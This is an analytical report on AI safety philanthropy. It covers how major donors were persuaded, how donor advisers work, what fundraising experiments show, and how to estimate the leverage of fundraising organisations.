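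For years Tallinn gave seed money to capable people who shared his aims, and gave more to those who stayed and did good work. He began to scale up his giving in 2017. His half-joking reason was that the human economy may not survive human-level AI, so there is little point in saving money that would then be worthless. Fear seems to have played only a small part. Tallinn said in April 2026 that humanity's situation looks horrible when he reasons about it, but that he has never felt this intuitively and doesn't lose sleep over it.

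Tallinn has used a different method to persuade other people, lending his reputation as a practical software engineer to arguments that sound strange coming from unknown theorists. The philosopher Huw Price had heard the case for existential risk many times but began to take it seriously only when someone like Tallinn did. The two later co-founded a Cambridge research centre on threats to humanity's survival. The centre also studies climate change and nuclear war, which Tallinn described to Popular Science as "gateway drugs" for people who aren't yet worried about AI.

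### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

Tuna left her job as a journalist in 2010 to work out how she and Moskovitz should give away most of his Facebook fortune. She interviewed hundreds of people. In Good Ventures' *Our Story*, the couple recall that most interviewees told them to follow their passions, which helped them little because they were open to any cause. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), Tuna said that if every major donor followed their passions, philanthropy would miss some of the best chances to help people.

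An early conversation with Holden Karnofsky was a turning point for Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In South Park Commons' *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat*, he says they met in 2012 and that the couple wanted to give away several billion dollars within their lifetimes. Together they launched GiveWell Labs to look for riskier giving with higher potential reward, and it grew into Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The couple already took rare disasters seriously. Cha (2014), in *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*, reports that they thought about asteroid strikes when they decided to give their money away.

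Open Philanthropy's researchers arrived at AI by comparing causes. They looked for problems that were important, that other funders neglected and where progress seemed possible. Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI by 2016, when he announced that Open Philanthropy would make the risks from AI a priority. Securing the field's largest source of money therefore depended partly on persuading Moskovitz's adviser. Tallinn's phone call in 2011 didn't persuade Karnofsky, but continuing to argue with him over the following years might have done more good than trying to reach Moskovitz directly.

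### Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin

Musk, like Tallinn, invested early in DeepMind. Kahn reports that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom also influenced Musk. In August 2014 Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following January he attended a Future of Life Institute (FLI) conference in Puerto Rico, where leading AI researchers met to discuss safety. Days later he gave FLI $10 million for research, about three times what the field spent in 2015. He said he did so because leading researchers thought safety was important and he agreed with them.

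Persuading a rich technologist that AI will transform the world risks leading him to build it himself. Musk was concerned about AI but didn't become a regular donor to outside safety research. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and started another AI company, xAI, in 2023.

Buterin's gift to FLI came from Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him half of all their coins without asking. The price soared in 2021, and he gave a large share to Covid relief in India and another to FLI. One wiki page values the FLI gift at $665 million. He asked developers to send any future coins straight to charity, because he didn't want that kind of power. He needed little persuading about AI, since he had already given MIRI about $760,000 in the winter of 2017–18. In a 2023 essay he wrote that he's optimistic about most technology but sees superintelligent AI as an exception, because it could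 displace humans as the dominant species.

No fundraiser could have planned this, but it helped that FLI could accept an unusual asset at short notice. Tallinn also keeps most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. When he gave about $750,000 of it to Faculty, a British AI company, for safety work, he avoided capital gains tax that would have reduced the gift. Faculty's accountants had to find someone who knew how to record a cryptocurrency donation.

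### Jan Beckers and an unfulfilled promise

Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million in September 2026 and plans to spend it over three to seven years, which is roughly €7–17 million a year. In GTR Foundation's *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million to Reduce Risks* (2026), he calls AI the most consequential technology of our time. He wants more people working full time on cybersecurity, biosecurity and human control of AI, and on preventing a few individuals from gaining too much power.

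Jan Beckers doesn't name anyone who persuaded him. He and his sister Lisa founded the GTR Foundation in 2023, and it had already supported groups such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In its longer German announcement, *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026), the foundation cites recent AI incidents and an essay by Dario Amodei calling for slower AI development. Amodei published the essay on September 12, two days before the fund opened, so the essay probably did more to publicise the gift than to prompt it.

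Most of the €50 million has been pledged but not yet paid, and another large pledge seems not to have been paid at all. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund reports that this doesn't seem to have happened and that the announcement is no longer on the fund's website. That money would have been more than half of what SFF gave in 2025. A charity that had hired staff in expectation of it would have been in trouble, and it would have been a mistake for an adviser to count the announcement as a success.

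### What a donor adviser does

Longview Philanthropy usually meets a new donor through someone the donor knows. In its service description, Longview promises to let that person decide how its staff approach the donor. Staff then hold an introductory call to ask about the donor's interests and circumstances.

Longview then teaches clients about AI, biosecurity or nuclear weapons, starting from what they already know, and introduces them to experts and other philanthropists. It also holds dinners with a presentation and questions, including one for finance professionals in December 2024 and one for employees of a technology company in February 2025. Longview has also organised a summit on nuclear risk for signatories of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth.

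The donor then makes a first grant. Longview recommends recipients, checks them and helps with the paperwork. A donor who doesn't want to choose can pay into one of its private funds, such as the Frontier AI Fund, which supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Over time, single grants can become a portfolio that the adviser revises every few months. Longview also assesses what its clients' grants have achieved. It reports on the private funds only to their donors, which lets it support confidential and risky projects but prevents outsiders from checking the results.

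Longview designed this full service for people who give more than $1 million a year and might later give far more. In 2025 it added a lighter service for people who give more than $100,000 and already understand the case for AI safety.

| Organisation | Who it serves | What donors get | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $1M a year for full advice; $100,000 for the lighter service and private funds | Education, recommendations, private funds | 37 staff; more than $75M directed in 2025, all causes |
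| Coefficient Giving | $250,000 a year for AI safety | Free advice and a tailored portfolio | More than 20 AI safety donors by October 2025 |
| Founders Pledge | Technology entrepreneurs | Research and funds for several causes | More than 1,700 members in an older count |
| Astralis Foundation | Donors who meet its gift policy | A share in a pooled fund | More than a dozen donors; over $60M mobilised in 2026 by August |

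Longview's public fund shows why the organisation concentrates on the rich. In 2025 the fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people, about $690 each, which was about 2 per cent of the money Longview directed that year. Longview is now closing the fund.

Coefficient's advisers mainly serve people who have big ambitions but don't want to build a foundation. One client, Anna McKelvey, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that giving through collaborations saves her and her husband from competing for staff and repeating other people's work. She was funding a campaign against lead poisoning. By November 2025, outside donors had given at least $300 million on Coefficient's advice, most of it to global health. These donations are good evidence that rich people will act on Coefficient's research, but weaker evidence that they'll do so on AI. Coefficient evidently expects demand to grow, since in October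 2026 it appointed a managing director, Joe Huston, to expand its advisory work.

Founders Pledge reaches entrepreneurs earlier. Members promise to donate part of what they make when they sell their companies, often years before they have any cash. That's a sensible time to ask, because founders are giving up a share of an uncertain future fortune instead of money they already have. But members can choose any cause, so the organisation's fund for global catastrophic risks has to compete with other causes for their interest.

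Astralis also recruits donors, but its staff choose the grants. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. This rules out many of the field's richest potential donors, but it lets the groups Astralis supports in Europe and Asia show that their money doesn't come from the companies they may want governments to regulate.

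None of these totals shows how much extra giving an adviser caused. Longview's lighter service accepts only people who already plan to give to AI safety, so it mostly changes which projects they choose. The full service could change much more, since some of its clients begin with little knowledge of AI. Judging its effect requires knowing what each client planned to do before the first call, which advisers could easily ask and record.

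### The argument over cold emails

Someone in a WhatsApp group recently asked for donation recommendations to pass on to Anthropic employees. Everyone replied with their own charity, fund or pet project, and many of the suggestions ignored the request. One of those who replied, an adviser with a small firm and a global health fund, later wrote a public plea to charities to stop sending unsolicited emails to staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

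According to the adviser, some employees get up to 20 such emails a week from charities and wealth managers, and suspect that the senders are scraping or guessing their addresses. He argued that the emails almost never work, harm the sender's reputation, and hurt every other charity by making donors defensive and burying good proposals under bad ones. He told charities to earn high ratings from evaluators that AI company staff already trust, and to prepare a detailed plan for growth. He said donors and their advisers would then find them.

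A fundraiser replied that she had succeeded with cold approaches. Donors differ, she wrote, and some welcome a thoughtful message about a project that suits them. She objected that without cold approaches, a charity with no connections would have to impress a few advisers and hope they let it through, in a community that critics already call elitist. She pointed out that a successful cold email lets a charity bypass people like the adviser.

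Both have an interest in the answer. The adviser earns his living as an intermediary and admitted that recommending intermediaries was convenient for him. The fundraiser benefits if cold approaches remain acceptable. Neither said how many emails people had sent or how much money the emails raised.

Cold emails can pay off for the sender and still do harm overall. Suppose an email takes ten minutes to write and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing in $50,000. It earns $50 on average, a good return for ten minutes. But if each recipient spends five minutes on it, donors lose about 83 hours for every gift. The sender gets the whole benefit and suffers almost none of the harm, so appeals for restraint are unlikely to stop the practice.

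The adviser's strongest claim, that cold emailing has negative expected value even for the sender, is therefore doubtful as a general rule. He's probably right about mass emails, but the fundraiser's experience suggests that a charity sometimes succeeds when it has read a donor's public writing and sends one short, relevant message. Tallinn's first contact with Yudkowsky was also a cold email, though in that case the donor wrote it.

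Public platforms such as Manifund and Lightcone Commons avoid some of the problem, because donors can look at proposals when they choose to. But new donors still have to learn that these sites exist, and they need help sorting through hundreds of proposals.

### Do advisers make donors alike?

Critics worry, with some reason, that advisers lead people with different interests and experience to adopt the same view. Coefficient refers donors to Longview's funds. Open Philanthropy once recommended a two-year grant of about $1.03 million to Founders Pledge for its general costs. Founders Pledge and Longview then joined other funders in a consortium on nuclear risk, which chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications. Such co-operation saves work and allows larger grants, but people who share research and fund one another may also make the same mistakes.

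Coefficient Giving replies that it usually advises donors on their own giving instead of putting their money in one central fund. It also thinks donors' identities matter, because a conservative policy group benefits from conservative funders and a European group from European ones. Coefficient has occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar, to help grantees depend less on Good Ventures.

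This works well against reliance on one donor's money, but less well against reliance on one group's judgement. Suppose a lab has ten equal donors, and eight of them follow the same adviser. The lab's funding looks diverse from the outside, because no donor provides more than 10 per cent of its income. But if the adviser loses confidence in the lab, it could lose 80 per cent of that income within a year.

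Clients can ignore advice, and knowledgeable donors are already selective. When Longview advertised its funds for 2026, one commenter recommended the Frontier AI Fund but not the fund for research on whether AI systems can have experiences, because he expected the latter's grants to be poorly aimed. That fund's manager replied to defend its approach. A donor who has just learned about the field from Longview is much less likely to challenge its advice.

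Advisers could test how serious this is by publishing the share of their clients' money that goes to groups their own organisation or Coefficient also funds. They could also show clients the best case against each recommendation, written by someone who opposes it. Tallinn went further in his early years, supporting 11 organisations by 2018 because he wanted different approaches and hoped one might work. A donor who isn't an expert can do the same by hiring two advisers who disagree.

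### Is it wrong to target the rich?

Another objection is that planning how to meet and persuade a rich stranger can mean treating that person as a means to an end. One forum user was shocked to hear a billionaire technology investor say in an interview that he had been too busy to think much about philanthropy. The user asked whether anyone had a "six degrees of separation plan" to get dinner with him. Someone replied that recruiting such people was thankless, because it could take 5–30 years with "mostly-apathetic and highly selfish" people and still produce nothing.

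The objection in that exchange is understandable, but asking someone for money doesn't in itself wrong them. Tuna spent two years looking for the kind of help that advisers now offer, and might have been glad to be offered it sooner. Asking becomes unethical when it involves deception or pressure, such as pretending to be a donor's friend to get their money. A fair test is whether the adviser would be comfortable if the donor read the plan. Longview's dinners pass easily because the guests know why they are there, while a secret map of an investor's friends probably fails.

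Avoiding the subject of charity with wealthy people is also a subtler kind of disrespect. In the discussion about cold emails, one person realised that they did this with their richest acquaintances, fearing that one wrong phrase would make an acquaintance buy a yacht instead of donating. They decided that this was unfair to their acquaintances and that they should raise the subject more often. If a donor can judge an argument, it is respectful to make it openly and accept the answer.

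Advisers also have a practical reason to be honest with donors. A donor who discovers that an adviser manipulated them may stop giving and warn their friends, and the field depends on so few donors that a few such discoveries could seriously reduce its funding.

### Why so few donors come from outside technology

Tallinn, Moskovitz, Musk, Buterin, McCaleb and Beckers all made their fortunes in software, cryptocurrency or technology investing. By one estimate, there are about 3,300 billionaires, including roughly 1,000 in the United States and 400 in China. Many are over 50, made their money in older industries and avoid publicity. Hardly any of them are known to fund AI safety.

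The argument itself may be part of the explanation. Tallinn found it convincing because he had spent years watching programs do things he hadn't intended. A property developer has no comparable experience, and the usual examples assume some interest in computing. Campos and Schiff also observe that this branch of philanthropy focuses unusually heavily on technical problems, such as understanding how AI models work. Someone who normally funds hospitals or schools may feel unable to judge most of it.

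Another explanation is that few people have asked them. The field's recruiters tend to live in San Francisco, New York and London, and already know young technology founders. Tallinn met Yudkowsky while he was in the Bay Area for other meetings, and an oil executive in Texas is unlikely to have a similar meeting by chance. If advisers rely on introductions from existing donors, who mostly know other technologists, new donors will mostly be technologists too.

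Older donors may also prefer causes close to home. An adviser who has spoken at many companies expected this attitude, but was pleasantly surprised by how many people in their forties and fifties began donating after his talks. They were employees giving to anti-poverty charities, though, so this is weak evidence of how billionaires would respond to AI safety. The adviser also thought that, in his circle, animal charities had done better than other causes at attracting old money.

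Studying the known donors can't show which explanation matters most, because persuasion worked on all of them. Donors may also be more varied than the public record shows, because most of Astralis's donors and most of Longview's clients are anonymous.

The best way to learn how to persuade wealthy people to fund AI safety would be to approach some of them. An adviser could spend two years meeting a hundred older business owners, and record how many took a second meeting and why the others declined. If most of them listened and were unconvinced, the field would need a better argument. If most had never heard the case, the field would need more people willing to make it outside the cities where it is usually made. One way to start is Tallinn's 2018 suggestion to describe AI as an environmental risk, because a machine that didn't need air or a mild climate would have no reason to preserve them.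 People who know nothing about software can understand that, and some of them already give to protect the environment.

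## What do experiments show about what moves donors?

Economists have tested fundraising appeals on tens of thousands of ordinary donors and a few thousand rich ones. Typically they randomly assign people to receive one of several letters that differ in a single paragraph, then compare what each group gives. The best-known trials raised money for civil liberties, children's music, microfinance and universities. None of these trials raised money for AI safety, so how far their results apply to it depends on why donors respond as they do.

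### Why people give, according to economists

The simplest theory is that donors care about the result. Someone who wants a lab to exist doesn't mind who pays for it, so if another donor contributes, the first can give less and still get the lab. This theory doesn't easily explain why many people give $50 to big charities, where a gift that size changes almost nothing.

The economist James Andreoni proposed around 1990 that people also enjoy the act of giving, and called this enjoyment a "warm glow". In his model, the same person can care about both the result and the glow. People may also give for their reputation, or because refusing someone who asks in person is uncomfortable.

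Matching offers help to tell these motives apart. If a sponsor adds *m* dollars to every dollar a donor gives, it costs the donor 1/(1 + *m*) dollars to get one dollar to the charity. That price is 50 cents under a 1:1 match and 25 cents under a 3:1 match. Suppose someone would normally give $100, and a sponsor offers a 1:1 match:

- A donor who wants only the warm glow still gives $100, because the pleasure comes from their own cheque.
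- A donor who wants the charity to receive exactly $100 gives $50 and lets the sponsor supply the rest.
- A donor who cares about results, and wants more of them when they are cheaper, might give $120.
- A donor who cares about reputation changes their gift only if the match makes it look more impressive to other people.

Evidence that a charity works should matter most to donors who care about results. It should have little effect on people who give because it feels good, and might even put them off if statistics interrupt a moving story.

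### Matching offers

*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports an August 2005 test of matching gifts on 50,083 past donors to a liberal American civil liberties group. A third got the group's ordinary letter. The rest got the same letter with an added offer from a fellow member to match their gifts at 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1.

The match raised the share of people who gave from 1.8 to 2.2 per cent, and the money raised per letter from 81 to 97 cents, an increase of 19 per cent. The 3:1 match raised no more per letter than the 1:1 match, although fundraising consultants say that richer matches work better. Letters offering 1:1, 2:1 and 3:1 matches brought in 94 cents, $1.03 and 94 cents each. The sponsor paid much more at the higher ratios, so each dollar of matching money drew about 13 cents of extra giving at 1:1 and about 4 cents at 3:1.

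The rise in the number of donors is fairly secure, but the rise in money is less so, because the difference per letter is only about 1.9 times its standard error, which is borderline by the usual test of statistical significance. All the extra money came from states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where the match raised 55 per cent more per letter. This pattern is odd if donors were responding to price, since the match was worth the same in every state.

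Donors who ignore the match ratio may be giving for the warm glow, but then the match itself shouldn't affect them either. They may instead have taken the match as a sign of quality, because someone who knew the group well was willing to give it a lot of money. Karlan and List couldn't separate these explanations because the ordinary letter didn't mention a sponsor.

### Announcing a large gift

Huck and Rasul (2010) did separate them in *Matched Fundraising*. In June 2006 they worked with the Bavarian State Opera, which was raising money for music workshops for disadvantaged children. They randomly assigned 14,000 recent ticket buyers to four versions of a letter. One version mentioned no sponsor, another said a sponsor would give €60,000, and the other two said the sponsor would match gifts at 50 or 100 per cent, up to the same total.

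The table compares the average gift with the gift expected under two of the simple motives, with the €132 from the second letter as the starting point.

| Letter | Average gift | Prediction if donors want only the warm glow | Prediction if donors want the project to receive a fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sponsor | €74 | | |
| €60,000 gift, no match | €132 | €132 | €132 |
| 50% match | €101 | €132 | €88 |
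| 100% match | €92 | €132 | €66 |

Actual gifts fell between the two predictions, so most donors probably had mixed motives. Announcing the sponsor's donation had the largest effect, raising the average gift by 78 per cent. Offering the same money as a match lost much of that gain. A sponsor who would give anyway should therefore give without conditions and let the charity announce it. If the sponsor insists on a match, the charity should still accept, because the matching groups made larger gifts than the group that heard of no sponsor.

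Without the second letter, Huck and Rasul would have concluded that matching raises the average gift by 24–36 per cent. Karlan and List's result could include the same error. But the two trials may need different explanations, because the American match persuaded more people to give without raising the average gift, while the Munich announcement raised the average gift with no significant increase in how many people gave.

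A large early gift can also make a project seem achievable. If a campaign needs a minimum sum and everyone expects it to fall short, people have little reason to give. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested this by writing to 3,000 households for a university campaign. Contributions rose nearly sixfold when the money already raised went from 10 to 67 per cent of the goal. The opera had no such goal, so its donors were more likely responding to the sponsor's apparent confidence.

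In *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, Huck makes an exception for poor donors, who are more sensitive to price. Matching raised total giving by 37 per cent in an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan. That exception hardly applies to someone choosing where to send $1 million.

### What happens when researchers pool or repeat the studies

*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) combines 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers. An elasticity measures how strongly giving responds to its price. In the paper's July 2026 revision, the elasticity of the total a charity receives is −2.44 for matches and −0.73 for rebates, which return part of a gift to the donor, as a tax deduction does.

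Most of the figure for matches comes from the sponsor's money. By the paper's formula, a 1:1 match would produce an elasticity of −2 even if donors ignored it, because the charity's income would double. An elasticity of −2.44 means that donors raise their own gifts by about 11 per cent.

Results also vary widely between studies, so a charity can't use the average to predict what its own match will do. Clochard and colleagues estimate, for matches and rebates together, that if the price of giving halved, a new study would probably find that the cheques donors write changed by somewhere between a one-third drop and a rise of more than four-fifths. They also found signs that journals are more likely to publish strong results, and correcting for this roughly halves the average effect on those cheques.

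René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam looked for findings about charitable giving that hold when other researchers repeat the work. About 60 per cent of repeat studies agreed with the original, according to *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026). Repeat studies support asking people directly, especially face to face, and lowering the price of giving. Public recognition doesn't reliably increase giving and sometimes reduces it, and thank-you gifts made existing donors give less. Fewer than 1 per cent of publications on giving are repeat studies, so even the replicated findings may rest on only a few tests.

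These results are evidence against the theory that donors mainly want a better reputation. Social pressure explains them better, since it's harder to refuse a person than a letter. Many AI safety donors stay anonymous, which also suggests that public credit isn't their motive.

### Evidence and emotion

Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood tested whether proof that a programme works brings in more money. They added an insert to letters from Freedom from Hunger, a charity that combines small loans with business training. One version told a beneficiary's story. The other replaced the story's final paragraph with a description of rigorous research showing that the programme had improved women's businesses. A later mailing named Yale researchers as the source.

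J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment* reports that adding evidence of aid effectiveness to a mailed appeal made no difference on average. But people who had previously given at least $100 gave $12.98 more with the evidence, compared with an average of $92.17 without it. People who had given less were 1.4 percentage points less likely to give with the evidence, compared with a rate of 27.5 per cent without it. Karlan and Wood suggest that larger donors care more about impact, while analysis spoils the emotional appeal for smaller donors.

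That's plausible, but the overall effect was zero, and the pattern appears only after splitting donors into two groups, which moved in opposite directions. Chance can easily produce such patterns. Also, a "large" donor here had given $100. *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching* (Caviola and Greene, 2023) makes the case a little stronger because it found something similar with a different method. In its experiments, people who gave more also sent a larger share to a charity that experts rated as highly effective.

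AI safety appeals have no individual beneficiary to feature, which may matter less than fundraisers expect. Saeri, Slattery and colleagues (2023), in *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, reviewed 21 earlier reviews and listed a focus on individual beneficiaries among the best-supported techniques. But more direct tests have not supported this. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference between appeals about one person and appeals about many. In the five experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, people felt more for an identified victim but didn't give more. Bekkers and colleagues also list this effect among those that failed to replicate. In any case, fundraising techniques have small effects on average. Saeri and colleagues put the average correlation between a technique and giving at 0.08, which accounts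 for less than 1 per cent of the variation.

### Splitting a gift

In their main experiment, Caviola and Greene studied donors who already had a favourite charity. Each of 895 participants could give away up to $100 and keep the rest, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen person's decision. When participants had to choose between their favourite and an expert-recommended charity, 18 per cent chose the recommended one. When they could also split the gift equally, 52 per cent did so. The average amount going to the recommended charity rose 76 per cent, from $8.23 to $14.51, and total giving didn't change.

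The explanation seems to be that donors get more satisfaction from their first dollars to a favourite cause than from later ones. Raising the favourite's share from 10 to 40 per cent won over another 15 per cent of participants, but raising it from 60 to 90 per cent won over only 5 per cent. After giving their favourite a decent share, many people were willing to send the rest where experts thought it would do most good.

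The 76 per cent figure overstates the real-world effect, because donors can normally give to more than one charity. When participants could set the split themselves, the recommended charity got $11.96 on average, 45 per cent more than under the forced choice, and the typical participant gave it a quarter of the money.

The experiment closest to AI safety is a follow-up in which researchers varied whether the recommended charity worked on global poverty, animal welfare or global catastrophic risks. They found no significant difference in how much the option to split helped. This suggests that an abstract cause can benefit from the same offer, though it doesn't show that people like the three causes equally.

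Caviola and Greene then built a donation website, GivingMultiplier.org, which offers larger matches to donors who send more of their gift to a recommended charity. It raised more than $1.5 million in 14 months. Harvard Gazette's *Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (2023) reports that about a third of donors were willing to fund matches for other donors, so the site can draw its matching money from many small donors instead of one rich sponsor.

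### Experiments on rich people

Research on giving mostly concerns ordinary donors, although the rich give a disproportionate share of the money, as Kessler, Milkman and Zhang (2019) point out. Karlan and List, for example, excluded people who had previously given more than $1,000.

In *A Glimpse into the world of high capacity givers* (2023), Levin, Levitt and List tested appeals on more than 5,500 potential large donors to a university. Offering to match gifts increased donations, but only among recent donors, who often took longer to respond than small donors do. Levin and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive". Karlan and List counted only gifts that arrived within a month, so they might have missed donors like these.

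In *High-Capacity Donors' Preferences for Charitable Giving*, Alston, Eckel and colleagues (2018) report a trial at Texas A&M University in which high-income donors didn't respond to letters or emails at all. They suggest that rich people need more personal contact. Letting donors direct their gifts made no difference, but this is weak evidence that the option doesn't matter, because a trial can't show which appeal is better if neither gets a response.

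Both results count against mass emails to AI company staff, but a short personal note may still work.

### Do public promises hold?

The Giving Pledge, a promise to give away most of one's fortune, began in 2010. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, write that its follow-through "looks underwhelming", but they give no figures. They run the charity GiveDirectly and Founders Pledge, so they know many wealthy donors but also compete for their money.

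It's hard to say what figure would settle the matter. The pledge has no legal force and no yearly schedule, and signatories can leave the money in their wills. Suppose someone signs with $2 billion, earns 7 per cent a year on it and gives away 3 per cent a year. After 15 years they have given about $1.2 billion and still have $3.6 billion. A supporter could accurately say they have given away 60 per cent of the fortune they started with, while a critic could accurately say they have given away only a quarter of the $4.8 billion total.

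A signatory can also count money as given long before any charity spends it. Allardice and Goldberg blame donor-advised funds, which hold more than $300 billion in the United States. The funds' providers usually earn fees for as long as the money stays. But Allardice and Goldberg report that about a quarter of the money leaves these accounts each year, compared with the 5 per cent that private foundations must pay out. Some of it only moves to other donor-advised funds, but the average account is clearly active. The complaint is stronger against dormant accounts, whose owners took the tax deduction years ago and have given nothing since.

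A charity should therefore ask people who pledge money how much they will give this year and to whom. The same question applies to the promises Anthropic's founders have made to give money.

### Which findings should hold for AI safety?

Economic theory predicts that the warm glow of giving matters more when a charity has more donors, because each person has less effect on the result. Someone who gives $10 million to a lab with a $15 million budget should therefore be moved more by the result than someone who sends $45 to a national charity. That's encouraging for anyone with a good project, but it also makes displacement more likely.

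This makes it risky to copy the opera's letter. The €60,000 gift it mentioned impressed people who knew little about the project. A donor like Tallinn might hear that Coefficient has given a lab $20 million and decide that the lab no longer needs him. The opera's letter also said that €60,000 wasn't enough to fund the whole project, and an AI safety group should do the same by explaining what the next $1 million would pay for.

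The finding most likely to apply to AI safety is that rich people respond to personal contact and to causes they already support. The trials of wealthy donors suggest this, the replication work supports asking in person, and Longview's reliance on introductions and dinners is consistent with it. Announcing a lead gift should also help a new organisation that needs a minimum sum to open, especially if the first donor is known for checking carefully.

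Large donors' interest in evidence probably carries over to AI safety too, though AI safety groups can't offer a trial like the one Freedom from Hunger had. They can instead show who uses their work, as with Cybench. Splitting donations between causes is promising for donors who already support another cause, since an adviser can ask for a quarter of next year's giving without asking them to stop supporting a hospital or university.

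The exact percentages are the least likely to carry over, and testing them on the field's main donors would be difficult. If an adviser randomly split 100 wealthy people between two approaches and 20 per cent of one group gave, about 45 per cent of the other group would have to give for the trial to reliably detect a difference. Smaller donors are much easier to study. Manifund could randomly vary whether visitors first see that an experienced regrantor has backed a project, and compare how much each group gives.

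## How much does a dollar spent on raising money bring in?

Rich donors seem to respond best to personal contact, which takes skilled staff whose salaries could have paid for research instead. Before paying for a donor adviser, a funder should therefore estimate the adviser's leverage, the value it adds for each dollar it costs:

leverage = money moved × counterfactual share × relative value ÷ cost

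The money moved is everything clients give on the adviser's recommendation, including what they would have given to AI safety anyway. The relative value is how much good each of those dollars does compared with a dollar of the best gift the funder could make itself. If leverage is above 1, paying the adviser does more good than making that gift.

### An invented adviser

Suppose an adviser costs $500,000 a year and moves $20 million, of which clients would have given 70 per cent to AI safety anyway. The counterfactual share is then 30 per cent. If the relative value is 0.8, the adviser adds $20 million × 0.30 × 0.8 = $4.8 million of value, or 9.6 times its cost.

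If the counterfactual share is only 3 per cent, the adviser adds $480,000 and its leverage is 0.96, so the funder would have done slightly better to give the $500,000 away. The break-even share is $500,000 ÷ ($20 million × 0.8), or about 3.1 per cent. In both cases the adviser could truthfully say that it moved $20 million.

This calculation treats the extra $6 million as money that would otherwise have done no good. *Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022), a guide to Founders Pledge's method for judging fundraising groups, makes the same simplification. But a client who gives more to AI safety may give less to malaria prevention. If the funder thinks the malaria gift would have been worth 0.3 per dollar, the gain falls from 0.8 to 0.5 per dollar and leverage falls from 9.6 to 6.

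The formula also leaves out improvements to gifts that clients would have made anyway. If the other $14 million would have gone to AI safety groups with a relative value of 0.5, and the adviser steered it to groups with a value of 0.8, that adds another $4.2 million of value. For clients who have already decided how much to give, this improvement may be most of what an adviser achieves.

### What fundraising organisations report

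The most detailed evaluations come from Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) explains the method at length, and its *2025 Impact evaluation* updates the results. Coefficient Giving has published a combined figure for the fundraising groups it supports, and Founders Pledge gives a ratio for its own work in its *Impact Summary* (2026).

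| Organisation | Period | Dollars raised per dollar spent | Adjusted for what donors would have given anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | 2020–2022 | 30 | Yes |
| Giving What We Can | 2023–2024 | 6, or 0.9 on pessimistic assumptions | Yes |
| Giving What We Can | 2025 | 7 | Yes |
| All fundraising groups Coefficient supports | 2025 | 5–6, on about $300M moved | Probably |
| Ten newer groups among them | 2025 | About 5, on about $14M moved | Yes |
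| Founders Pledge | 2025 | 16.90 to its recommended charities; 31.10 to all charities | Not stated |

None of these figures is specifically about AI safety. Coefficient's groups raise money for global health, and Giving What We Can's donors support several causes. A funder who cares only about AI safety would place no value on a dollar for mosquito nets. For that funder, Giving What We Can's leverage of 7 drops below 1 if less than about 14 per cent of the extra money goes to AI safety.

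Whitfield estimates that an average pledger gives about $100,000 before retiring. About 77 per cent of pledge donations go to charities that Giving What We Can considers highly effective, and surveys suggest that about 33 per cent wouldn't have happened without the organisation. Counting only donations that meet both conditions leaves roughly $25,000. Discounting gifts that arrive many years later reduces this to about $15,000.

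The drop from 30 to 6 has several causes. Giving What We Can's yearly costs rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, partly because of the one-off costs of becoming independent of its parent organisation. New pledges fell from about 1,200 a year to 700. Newer data also showed that only about 30 per cent of pledgers still recorded donations after five years, whereas the earlier evaluation had assumed that average giving held steady. Whitfield also stopped counting most gifts from very large donors.

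Other calculations give different answers. *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can* puts the 2023–2024 figure at 8.3 to 9.2, mainly because it models pledgers' future donations differently. Reasonable modelling choices can therefore change the result by up to half for the same donors.

### Why the largest donors matter most

Whitfield's surveys asked people how much they would have given if they had never encountered Giving What We Can. The answers depended strongly on how much they gave:

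- For ordinary pledgers, the counterfactual share was about 37 per cent.
- For the largest pledgers, excluding those who gave over $1 million a year, it was about 14 per cent.
- For five of the largest donors who hadn't taken a pledge, it was 0.3 per cent. Only one of the five had given more because of Giving What We Can, and the increase was about $4,000.

Applying the ordinary pledgers' share to everyone would greatly overstate the total, because most of the money comes from people who were going to give it anyway. A single gift can also change the estimate a lot. Whitfield left out a $10 million donation from an anonymous donor who couldn't be surveyed. Counting it in full would have raised the multiplier from 6 to about 8.5.

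Asking about counterfactuals doesn't always lower an estimate. For ordinary pledgers, the share rose from 26 per cent in the earlier evidence to 38–40 per cent in the new surveys, which had larger samples. But respondents were guessing how their lives would otherwise have gone, and many people didn't reply. Whitfield assumed that Giving What We Can had half as much influence on non-respondents as on respondents, and admits having no strong reason for that figure.

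The evidence on the richest donors is especially thin. Both million-dollar pledgers who answered the earlier survey said Giving What We Can had no effect on their giving, but the organisation now reports that several donors at that level say it affects how much they give. Three of the five large donors without a pledge also said it had influenced which charities they chose. The 0.3 per cent figure doesn't count this influence.

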